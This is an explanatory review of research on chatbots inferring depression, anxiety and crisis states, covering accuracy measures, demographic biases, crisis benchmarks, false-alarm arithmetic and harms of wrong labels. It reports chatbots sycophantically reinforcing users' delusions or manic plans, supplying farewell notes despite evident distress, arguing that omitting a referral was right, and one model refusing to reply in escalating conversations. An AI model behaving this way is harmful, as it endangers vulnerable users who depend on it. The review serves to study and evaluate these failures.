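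The PHQ-9 would fare no better in this comparison, so the comparison does not prove that the models are useless. If the PHQ-9 correctly classified 85% of people with depression and 85% of people without it, its accuracy would also be 85%. Yet it would find about 69 of the 81 people with depression in this sample, while the imaginary program would find none. Accuracy gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, so when a condition is uncommon, it mostly measures how well a test classifies people without the condition.

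The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative. It is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no answers, in this case the model's and the SCID's:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers (true positives and true negatives), while FP and FN are the numbers of false alarms and missed cases. An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The formula is undefined for a program that always outputs "no", but researchers usually set the MCC to 0 in that case.

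Across the five models and four tasks, the MCC ranged from 0.16 to 0.38. A model could score 0.38 by finding 35 of the 81 people with depression and wrongly flagging 35 of the other 474. Its accuracy would be 85%, the same as if it had answered "no" for everyone. Such a model would clearly be detecting something in the interviews, but it would miss more than half of the cases. A test with the PHQ-9's accuracy would have an MCC of about 0.57 in the same sample.

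The model that ranks highest on one measure can rank lowest on the other. In *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict people's PHQ-8 answers from 100 DAIC-WOZ interviews. When the researchers reduced each answer to yes or no, GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy, at 75.9%, but the lowest MCC, at 0.25. A model from Cohere had an accuracy of 75.0% and the highest MCC, at 0.35.

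Small models that a clinic could run on its own computers to keep transcripts private seem weaker still. In *Large Language Model in Automatic Depression Detection*, Ling and Chorney (2026) tested several on the DAIC-WOZ interviews, and the most accurate scored 67.7%. Always answering "not depressed" would be right for about 70% of the interviews with public labels. Ling and Chorney conclude that such models are not yet good enough for clinical use.

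Newer models might do better, but they cannot recover symptoms that never come up in the conversation.

### Differences by sex and race

In the SCID benchmark, all five models judged depression more accurately in men than in women. The gap ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini to 17 for Llama 3, which classified 89% of men and 72% of women correctly. For anxiety, four of the five models were 10 to 16 points more accurate for men, although Zhu and colleagues describe the differences as smaller and less consistent. For PTSD, Llama 3 was more accurate for women (71%) than for men (59%).

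The models were also 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate for depression in non-White participants than in White participants. For anxiety, the gap was 8 to 15 points with four of the models, while GPT-4.1 mini was right 71% of the time in both groups. Accuracy for PTSD differed little between the groups. More than three-quarters of the sample was White, and the researchers combined everyone else into one group, so the results cannot show how the models perform for any particular minority.

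These gaps are a warning sign, but they are hard to interpret because accuracy depends on how common a condition is. If 10% of the men and 20% of the women had depression, a program that answered "no" for everyone would be right for 90% of the men and 80% of the women, even though it was no better at detecting depression in men. Comparing sensitivity and specificity between groups would show whether the models miss a larger share of cases among women or wrongly flag a larger share of healthy women, errors that have very different consequences.

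### Why did a model miss people with symptoms?

Zhu and colleagues also examined the explanations that GPT-4.1 mini wrote before its answers. They used a program to count words related to symptoms, to difficulty functioning, and to coping, support or normal functioning. They then compared cases the model had detected with cases it had missed.

The model's explanations contained more symptom words for the anxiety and PTSD cases it missed than for those it detected, which suggests that it didn't miss these people because it found no symptoms. The explanations averaged 4.2 symptom words for missed anxiety cases and 3.5 for detected ones. For PTSD, the averages were 6.3 and 4.7. Explanations for missed anxiety cases also had more words about coping and support, with an average of 1.3 compared with 0.7, but the difference for PTSD was small enough to be chance. Explanations for missed depression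 cases were notable for rarely mentioning difficulty functioning.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model often recognised symptoms but gave them less weight when someone also seemed to be coping. It could plausibly miss people who hold down a job and see their friends while feeling terrible. The interviewers had asked everyone about coping and support, so even very unwell people had a reason to mention them.

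In the word counts, some symptoms that appear to be recognised may be ones the model had ruled out. In a sample answer printed in the study, the model writes that there are no clear reports of "persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness". All three terms are on the list of symptom words, and the study does not describe any step that excludes symptoms the model says are absent. The list of coping words has a similar problem, because it includes "therapist" and "family", which can also appear in accounts of illness or conflict.

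Giving weight to coping may also be reasonable, because people whose explanations contained more words about coping were also less likely to have depression or an anxiety disorder according to the SCID. For anxiety, the link with the model's answers was only slightly stronger than with the diagnosis (standardised coefficients of −0.53 and −0.45). The gap was larger for depression (−0.78 and −0.48), so the model may have given coping too much weight there. Changing only the sentences about coping in a transcript and running the model again would test this directly.

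### What a flag means when few people are depressed

Suppose a chatbot's inferences were as accurate as the PHQ-9 was in its original study, with a sensitivity and specificity of 88%. That is generous, given the results against the SCID. The positive predictive value (PPV) would be

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies this to 1,000 users of a general chatbot, 5% of whom are depressed, and to 1,000 patients at a clinic, 30% of whom are depressed.

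| | 5% depressed | 30% depressed |
|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 50 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 44 | 264 |
| Missed | 6 | 36 |
| Wrongly flagged | 114 | 84 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 28% | 76% |

A negative result, by contrast, is more reliable for the general users, because 6 of the 842 unflagged people have depression, compared with 36 of the 652 unflagged people at the clinic.

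The imaginary model with an MCC of 0.38 would do worse. Among the 1,000 general users, it would find about 22 of the 50 people with depression and wrongly flag about 70 others. So most of its flags would be wrong, and not being flagged would be less reassuring.

### What does inference add to a two-minute questionnaire?

The PHQ-9 takes a couple of minutes and is free to score, and people can see what they are being asked. Guo and colleagues report that a HopeBot session, which is meant to produce the same score, lasts about 25 minutes. For people willing to answer nine questions, inference from conversation has not been shown to work better than the questionnaire.

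But many people never get the form, or fill it in only once. In the Cincinnati hospital's records, Ignashina and colleagues found that 57% of nearly 25,000 young patients had completed the PHQ-9 at least once and only 23% had done so twice. Some departments rarely used it, and patients who gave negative answers to a two-question version did not go on to the rest. A model that reads existing notes could pick up missed school or poor sleep between questionnaires. HopeBot may help people who find the form confusing. A third of its users (44 people) asked for clarification, and 41 of them found the explanations helpful.

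Inference could also help decide when to offer the questionnaire. In the example with 50 depressed people among 1,000, the chatbot would flag 158 users and could ask only them to complete the PHQ-9. If the form had its usual accuracy of 85% and its mistakes were unrelated to the chatbot's, about 37 people with depression and 17 without it would score above the cut-off. About 69% of the final flags would be correct, compared with 28% with the chatbot alone.

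However, this procedure would miss about 13 of the 50 people with depression, compared with 7 or 8 if everyone filled in the form. In practice, the improvement would probably be smaller, because someone who sounds depressed while grieving or exhausted may also score high on the PHQ-9. A chatbot could instead offer the nine questions to anyone who wants them, without first guessing who is depressed.

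## Can chatbots recognise and respond to a crisis?

Recent chatbots usually recognise when a user says plainly that they are thinking of suicide, and rarely give a dangerous reply. They do worse when the user only hints at danger, when the danger builds up over many messages, or when the user doesn't see it as danger.

### Suicidal thinking, psychosis and mania

Suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania look different in conversation. People with suicidal thoughts often know that something is wrong, and some will say so if asked. Psychosis alters a person's thinking, beliefs and perception, and often involves delusions, which are false beliefs held with complete conviction. A person with a delusion is therefore more likely to ask a chatbot about the belief than to mention a symptom. The signs of mania include grandiose ideas, extra energy and less need for sleep, according to the Australian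 Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Someone in a manic state may feel wonderful and want a chatbot's help with a business plan during the night.

A model can handle one kind of crisis well and another badly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that GPT-5 originally gave the desired kind of reply in 77% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but in only 27% of those about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms. After an update in October 2025, the rates were 91% and 92%.

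OpenAI wrote its own standard for these tests, and an automated grader applied it. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm and 39% fewer about psychosis and mania. But they agreed on what counted as a good reply only 71 to 77% of the time.

### From rating replies to writing them

In the 2025 study of 24 invented scenarios, three chatbots only rated possible replies to a suicidal person. Moen (2026), in *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis*, summarises several other tests from that period in which models had to write the replies. In a RAND study, clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, and three models answered each question 100 times. None of the models directly answered the questions at the highest level of risk. ChatGPT's responses differed little across the levels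 between the two extremes. It gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78% of the time and to low-risk questions 73% of the time.

Another study tested 29 chatbots with the same series of messages, which ended with a stated plan for suicide. Only five of the 29 ever asked directly about suicidal thoughts. All five general-purpose chatbots met a minimum standard, but only 10 of the 24 apps made for mental health did.

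Newer models do much better. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated over 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It reported in August 2026 that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. However, most were too willing to help with suicide-related fiction or farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent, as Axios' *Study* (2026) reports. Some replies urged the user to seek support but still supplied the text, so they would pass a test that only checks for a helpline number.

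### Recognising a crisis without referring the user

In the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to help. The article is almost certainly based on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI.

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Some have one message, and most of the others have three. Each conversation has a list of about ten things a good reply should do, such as naming a suitable crisis service. A language model drafted most of the lists, and the clinicians then rewrote them heavily. Three other models checked 25 models' replies against the lists, and their verdicts matched clinicians' verdicts slightly better than the clinicians' verdicts matched one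 another.

The table shows the percentage of criteria that models met, weighted by importance.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98% | 99% |
| Avoid harmful content | 95% | 97% |
| Show compassion | 85% | 97% |
| Recognise the crisis | 83% | 93% |
| Point to suitable help | 70% | 87% |
| Calm the situation | 46% | 75% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8% | 85% |

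When a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one criterion for pointing to help 35.3% of the time. Most of these failures were generic or incomplete advice rather than a missing referral. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete replies and found that 5.5% of the conversations offered no route to human help, and 18% offered none in the final reply. Multiplying these percentages by 35.3% gives about 2% of recognised crises with no route to human help at all, and about 6% with none in the final reply.

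Longer replies also scored higher. The best model overall, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, compared with 71.4% for the median model. Its typical reply was 747 words long, more than twice the median and possibly more than a frightened person would read. A simple adjustment for length would move the model from first place to seventh.

Rein and colleagues also showed models one of their own inadequate replies beside a reply that met the missing criterion. The models nearly always picked the better reply when given the criterion, but usually picked their own without it. The ability to rate replies therefore no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Llama 4 Maverick is an extreme case. It was one of the three judges, yet its own replies met only 20% of the criteria for recognising a crisis.

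Of the explanations models gave for preferring a reply without the required referral, 39% included an explicit argument that leaving it out was right. The omission may sometimes be justified, since a helpline number in every message can feel dismissive.

### What K-Bench measures

A good response to a crisis often begins with questions, and *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask them. GPT-4o played 200 invented patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. Of these, 160 faced at least one of four risks (suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse) and 40 faced none. The patients also differed in their history, their sources of support and how readily they disclosed information. The researchers tested 33 models in 125 configurations, which varied the instructions and the amount of reasoning.

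Six clinicians rated 151 of the conversations, with at least three ratings for each. GPT-4o, which also served as the automated judge, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. GPT-4o matched the consensus every time on the clinical judgement part of the test, but the average score there was 99.8 out of 100, so a judge that always gave a pass would have matched it almost as often.

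The clinicians agreed less often on how severe a risk was. For suicide risk, they chose the same level 66% of the time, and GPT-4o matched their consensus 78% of the time. Many disagreements were about whether a risk was high or imminent, which matters when someone has to decide whether to call an ambulance.

Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99, with GPT-5.5 highest. Scores for handling risk ranged more widely, from 52 to 96, with Claude Fable 5 highest. Most of the difference came from risk exploration, which includes asking how immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. A weak model could sound kind without finding out whether someone was safe. The average score for exploration was 80, but the worst configuration scored 22.

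Instructions to behave like a therapist raised the risk score in only 24 of 61 comparisons, and extra reasoning raised it in 9 of 30. Both changes helped some models and harmed others, so a developer would have to test the exact configuration that people will use.

Vowels and colleagues checked whether the simulated patients were realistic by comparing their language with 50 conversations between real people and a chatbot called Amanda. The studies that supplied those conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison cannot show that a simulated suicidal patient talks like a real one. K-Bench also scores only four risks, which do not include psychosis or mania.

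A high score on K-Bench also does not mean that a model can predict who will attempt suicide. Clinicians predict attempts better than chance, but they miss many people and raise many false alarms.

### Why long conversations are harder to judge

A single message often contains too little evidence to identify a crisis. Suppose 0.15% of users are planning suicide, and they are five times as likely as other users to make each of three remarks: that they are sleeping badly, that they are a burden, and that they are putting their affairs in order. One remark raises the probability that a user is planning suicide from 0.15% to about 0.75%. If the remarks are independent, all three raise it to about 16%, because each multiplies the odds by five.

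A model that judges every message separately would never estimate the risk of suicide at more than 0.75%. But simply adding up the cues would overestimate the risk, because real remarks are not independent. Someone with a terminal illness might make all three remarks for reasons unrelated to suicide.

The chatbot's earlier replies can also skew its later ones, and it may keep offering the same reassurance after the user's situation has become much worse. Some evidence of a crisis may be in a separate conversation that the chatbot cannot see.

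Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The six models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged slowly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 2,000 separate messages rather than in conversations, and all of them still handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly.

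In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer conversations, though the longer ones may have been harder. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label each turn to find where conversations went wrong, but the clinicians' agreement was close to chance. If experts can't agree on when a conversation became unsafe, it is difficult to train a model to notice that moment or test whether it does.

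Some chatbots respond to rising risk more reliably than others. In a small study that Moen describes, researchers tested three chatbots on scenarios that worsened over seven days. On the last day, ChatGPT referred the user to human help in all nine runs, DeepSeek in four, and Replika, a companion chatbot, in one.

OpenAI has tried to help ChatGPT recognise danger across separate conversations by having it keep short notes about earlier warning signs for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It does not give the starting rate, which could not have been above 67% if it rose by half. Yet in October 2025 the company had estimated that its models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. The newer test was probably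 much harder, so measured reliability seems to depend heavily on which conversations a company chooses to test.

### How agreement can feed a delusion

A chatbot's ordinary helpfulness can do active harm if it fails to notice a delusion, whereas a reply that misses suicidal thoughts may be bland and useless. Suppose a man asks how to find out which neighbour is sending him messages through the television. A chatbot that takes the question at face value may suggest keeping a log of the messages, which implies that they are real and seems to confirm his belief. When he returns with his log, the earlier reply is part of the conversation, so the chatbot is more likely to help him interpret the entries.

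Sycophancy makes this more likely. Anthropic describes it as a tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. When a user is manic, it may lead a chatbot to respond enthusiastically to a reckless plan.

*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of real conversations, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, including dangerous ones. Such an analysis cannot show how common this is among all users, or whether the chatbots caused the delusions.

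Simulations are better for comparing models, because every model can be tested with the same simulated user. Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. It had to test older models without the safeguards of the apps most people used them in, and it designed many of the simulated users to be difficult. Even so, the improvement is large, and the newest models vary enough that a user's choice of chatbot still matters.

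*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, is less reassuring. It tested nine chatbots across 810 simulated conversations. The chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities, according to GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026). The simulated users were adversarial, so the audit shows more about how chatbots can fail under pressure than about how often they fail in ordinary use.

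A chatbot can respond to a delusion without agreeing or arguing. In an example OpenAI published, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model's reply takes his fear seriously, states clearly that no outside force can steal thoughts, and suggests ways to calm down and people to contact. But a chatbot can only respond like this if it recognises the belief as a possible delusion, and a claim that a business partner is scheming is much harder to judge than one about aircraft stealing thoughts.

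### What a detector would find among a million users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

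The table shows what a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find among a million users, if OpenAI's rates are correct. This performance is far better than the depression screening results measured against clinicians' diagnoses.

| | Suicidal planning or intent | Psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the signs | 1,500 | 700 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 630 |
| Missed | 150 | 70 |
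| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 9,993 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 6% |

Specificity would have to be about 99.86% for half of the suicide flags to be correct. Improving sensitivity would help very little, because even if the detector caught all 1,500 people, only 13% of its flags would be correct.

A detector that checks every message must be even more accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent.

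The same problem makes OpenAI's estimates uncertain. A system with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 1% of users, nearly seven times the share OpenAI was trying to measure. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting a useful share of rare cases means tolerating false positives, and that small differences in method can change its figures significantly.

Some of the 9,985 people wrongly flagged for suicidal planning would still need help. They might be deeply distressed or have suicidal thoughts without any plan. Others would be novelists, nurses or worried parents who weren't writing about themselves.

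### How many false alarms are acceptable?

The answer depends on what happens after a flag. If p is the probability that a flag is correct, B the benefit of responding to someone in danger and C the harm of responding to someone who isn't, a response does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

With p at 12%, there are about 7.4 false alarms for every correct flag, so the benefit of responding to a correct flag must be more than 7.4 times the harm of responding to a false alarm. A gentle question about how someone is feeling easily meets this condition, because a novelist flagged by mistake loses only a few seconds. Showing a helpline number probably does too, although people may learn to ignore it if it appears too often.

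Refusing to reply can do harm, because an agitated person who gets no answer may reasonably feel rejected. One model in DistressBench gave no reply in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, so whatever blocked the replies mostly did so in the wrong conversations.

Human review takes staff time and reduces users' privacy. At 900 million weekly users, the detector in the table would produce about 10 million flags a week. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 21,000 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

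Contacting relatives or the police requires much stronger evidence. A false alarm could reveal a private conversation to an abusive parent or bring officers to the home of someone writing a crime novel. But caution also has risks, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report of missed alerts.

Asking users directly before escalating would reduce false alarms. Suppose the chatbot asks all 11,335 flagged users whether they are thinking of suicide, and their answers correctly identify 80% of those in danger and clear 95% of the others. That leaves 1,080 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so 68% are now correct, but if police were sent to everyone still flagged, about one visit in three would be a mistake. The system would also miss 420 of the 1,500 people in danger instead of 150, which is a good reason to keep offering support to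 everyone the first step flagged.

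## What harm do wrong inferences do, and to whom?

Accuracy studies count a model's errors but rarely track what happens to the people it got wrong, so claims about harm rest mostly on argument and individual cases.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 papers chosen from 3,137 search results. It lists 22 kinds of harm, all drawn from 32 papers that contain no new data. The list includes both suicidal crises and the confusion of having too many chatbots to choose from. Data security appears in 13 of the 32 papers, and false information and bias in 12 each. These counts show what worries people who write about chatbots, but how often most of the harms occur is unknown.

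Another 29 papers deal with chatbots as mental health support, and 18 of them test replies to invented cases or standard questions. These tests can identify a bad reply, but they can't establish whether it would harm a real user, who might ignore it. Diel and colleagues found no research on whether inappropriate replies worsen users' mental health. The one survey in this group suggests that regular users seldom see harmful content. The review excluded work on benefits, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

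### Missed disorders

Suppose a depressed woman tells a chatbot that she is exhausted and keeps snapping at her children. The chatbot mistakes her depression for ordinary stress and suggests going to bed earlier. If she would otherwise have seen a doctor that month, the mistake has delayed her treatment. If she would have told nobody, like most of the young chatbot users in the RAND survey, she may be no worse off. A count of missed cases therefore cannot measure how much chatbots delay treatment, which is still disputed.

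Axios reports that in Mpathic's role plays, models could sound supportive while missing serious risk. A kind tone might increase the harm, because someone who feels understood has less reason to seek a second opinion. The role plays could not test this because they had no real patients.

The most serious evidence comes from individual cases. ICT&Health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 news articles about 36 cases, part of a wave of reports linking chatbots to suicide and other severe outcomes. Journalists choose cases because they are shocking, and a news story can rarely establish what would have happened without the chatbot. Many such stories are also about chatbots encouraging harmful beliefs, which is a different failure from missing a disorder.

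Whether a model misses someone also depends heavily on which model they use. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* used 880 automated raters, built from 11 open models with various prompts and scoring methods, to assess 189 interviews. Two reasonably accurate raters (each with an AUC of at least 0.70) disagreed on whether a participant needed follow-up in an average of 40% of cases.

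Some raters flagged more people than others, but even raters that flagged the same number disagreed about roughly one participant in five. One app could therefore reassure the exhausted woman while another, with a similar accuracy score, tells her to see a doctor.

### False alarms and labels

A false alarm may frighten someone or change how they see themselves. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, describe self-stigma, in which people with a mental illness absorb public stereotypes and come to think less of themselves. Self-stigma can discourage them from seeking help. A healthy person who believes a chatbot's label could plausibly react the same way.

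Research on physical illness shows that people may behave differently once they are labelled as ill. In 1978, Brian Haynes and colleagues reported that steelworkers who learned from a screening programme that they had high blood pressure took much more sick leave afterwards. High blood pressure seldom causes symptoms, so the news probably explains much of the increase. However, these workers did have the condition, and they heard about it from medical staff, whose word may influence people more than a chatbot's guess.

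The claim that labels from chatbots cause harm still rests mostly on argument. Only one of the 32 conceptual papers in the review by Diel and colleagues mentions the risk that a chatbot reinforces someone's identity as a patient. A label can also be a relief, and a correct one can lead to treatment.

In some false alarms, the person has a real problem but the model misidentifies it. *Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook posts, found 31 categories of words associated with loneliness, 27 of which were also associated with depression. A model could easily mistake a lonely widower for a depressed one. Offering him the PHQ-9 does little harm, but if the model keeps steering him towards treatment for depression, he may get less help with finding company.

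A false alarm is harder to undo once it reaches someone else. The calculations for crisis detection show that many reports to parents or the police would be mistaken, but they do not measure how those reports would affect the people involved. Finding out would require following families after a mistaken report.

### Support meant for someone else

A chatbot that misjudges a user's traits may give advice that would suit someone else. Dialect is one source of such errors. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compares 19 models' ratings of texts in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 models rated the AAVE texts as more likely to express anger, although the difference was statistically significant for only nine. Sixteen rated the writers of the AAVE texts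 as less self-disciplined, and this difference was also significant for nine.

A chatbot that adapts to personality might take a grieving man's dialect as a sign of low conscientiousness, which includes self-discipline, and give him reminders and a daily plan when he wanted to talk. The study measured such mistaken judgements, but their effect on the support he would get is inferred.

Users may not notice when a chatbot's inference about them is wrong. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same vague personality sketch and told them it came from a test they had taken. They rated its accuracy at more than 4 out of 5 on average. Most people will recognise themselves in a statement that they can be too self-critical. If a chatbot describes someone in similarly general terms, their agreement is weak evidence that it has understood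 them, and they may go on to trust more specific claims that are wrong.

Professional ethics codes require therapists to fit treatment to the person. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether chatbots instructed to use cognitive behavioural therapy do this. For 18 months, the Brown University team observed seven trained peer counsellors, who held 110 sessions with chatbots about their own problems and discussed them in weekly meetings. Three licensed psychologists separately assessed 27 simulated sessions.

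The researchers sorted the problems into 15 ethical violations, several of which begin with a misreading of the person. One chatbot repeatedly labelled quite different thoughts "black-and-white thinking". In another session, a client from the Global South was upset about breaking her family's rules and hurting her mother, and the chatbot told her that her worth did not depend on other people. One of the psychologists commented that this reply had nothing to do with her culture, religion or values.

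The peer counsellors also encountered false alarms. A message about shame over a ritual from a minority religion triggered an automatic warning, and the system flagged accounts of abuse by women but not similar accounts about men. A warning about breaking the rules could be very hurtful to someone disclosing abuse for the first time.

These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. The chatbots ran on older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. To create the simulated sessions, the researchers took conversations between clients and human counsellors and had a model write the next reply at various points. The clients had been answering a human, so they could not correct the model. Some of the violations are also defined by principle rather than by their effect on clients. The researchers classify "I understand" as deceptive empathy on the grounds that a program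 has no self that could understand, whether or not the phrase comforts anyone.

### How the same reply can help one person and harm another

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests more systematically how a reply's effect depends on who receives it. The researchers invented 30 users, each with one of five vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or help with a risky plan. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

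Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and was instructed to stay in character and try to draw out unsafe replies. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the chatbot had clearly failed. Sonnet 4.5 also scored each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation as a whole.

Replies were most concerning for users with psychosis or mania and least concerning for those with OCD. But users with OCD got worse replies when they sought emotional dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan. When the researchers simulated a healthy adult with the same six aims, the scores were much better. This suggests that a reply which is harmless for most people can worsen a particular person's illness. For example, encouraging someone to check the front door again is ordinary advice, but it can reinforce the compulsion of someone who checks compulsively.

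Risk also grew as conversations went on, but correcting one reply early reduced it slightly. The researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each affected conversation with a safer one. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average, on a ten-point scale, than in the unaltered version, with no clear sign that the benefit was fading.

Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) score, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Claude models also played the users and judged the replies, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. They describe this as still the lowest, but the other chatbots' scores came from the tests run with Claude. A fair comparison would have used GPT-5 to test them all.

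The audit involved no real users, so it measured the chatbots' replies rather than harm to people. It also did not test whether the chatbots had inferred each user's condition correctly, and a chatbot could recognise mania and still encourage a reckless plan. The researchers used the models without the safeguards and memory of consumer apps, and these features could make real conversations safer or more dangerous.

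### A bad month mistaken for a personality

*Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* links young adults' depressive symptoms to the language they use in stories about bad events, but not in stories about good ones. According to the study, a negative tone could come from depression, anxiety or a lasting tendency to worry. A model given only the stories about bad events is unlikely to be able to tell which.

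Tone does contain some information beyond a person's current mood. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024) asked people to write about the past two weeks and fill in a depression questionnaire, then repeated the questionnaire three weeks later. The tone of the writing predicted how their symptoms changed, even after the researchers accounted for current symptoms and mood. This supports using text to estimate whose symptoms may worsen over the next few weeks, but not to label someone a neurotic person.

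If a chatbot mistakes a temporary state for a lasting trait, it may go on treating the user as fragile after they have recovered. The user might then avoid challenges they could manage, or come to expect anxiety. This is the least well-supported harm in this section. There is some evidence that states are confused with traits, including the rise in inferred neuroticism on Reddit's depression forums, but the later effect on a person's life is supported only by argument.

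### Black Americans

The best-known evidence that the language of depression differs between groups comes from *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans who had filled in the PHQ-9, half of them Black and half White, matched for age and gender. Among White participants, but not Black participants, those with more severe depression used "I" and "me" more often and wrote more about several themes, such as worthlessness and feeling like an outsider.

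The researchers then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from the posts. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A lack of Black people in the training data cannot by itself explain this result, because training on Black participants' posts did not help. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black Americans' language, or may show in ways the study did not measure, such as tone of voice.

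De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, offers a simpler explanation. People who already face prejudice have good reason to keep mental illness out of public Facebook posts. They may be more open with a chatbot, and a conversation also provides more context than a status update.

In a second reply, *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) objects that the researchers used weak models and left out important details of their method. Wang also finds it odd that the model trained on Black participants did better on White ones, since models normally do best on the kind of data they were trained on. But this could happen if Black participants' posts contained fewer signs of depression, perhaps for the reason De Freitas gives. Even a poor model would then have more signs to detect in White participants' posts.

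The finding is therefore a good reason to test chatbots separately for Black users, but it is weak evidence about what a current model would miss in a private conversation. Of the later studies, the SCID benchmark found lower accuracy for depression in non-White participants but grouped all minorities together, and the dialect study did not cover depression.

### Speakers of other languages

A model can judge the same content differently in different languages. Xu and Hu gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B social media posts in English and in Chinese translation, and asked how severe the writer's depression was. The models overestimated mild cases in both languages, but underestimated severity more often in Chinese. They also expressed more stigma towards mental illness when they answered questionnaires in Chinese. GPT-4o's average score for self-stigma about seeking help was 2.33 in English and 2.86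 in Chinese.

Translated posts do not show how Chinese speakers would describe their own distress. Many East Asian patients emphasise bodily symptoms such as tiredness or pain. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients with depression presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of White Australians. One common explanation is that a physical complaint lets people get help without being labelled mentally ill. A model that relies on expressions of sadness to detect depression could mistake these patients' depression for a physical illness.

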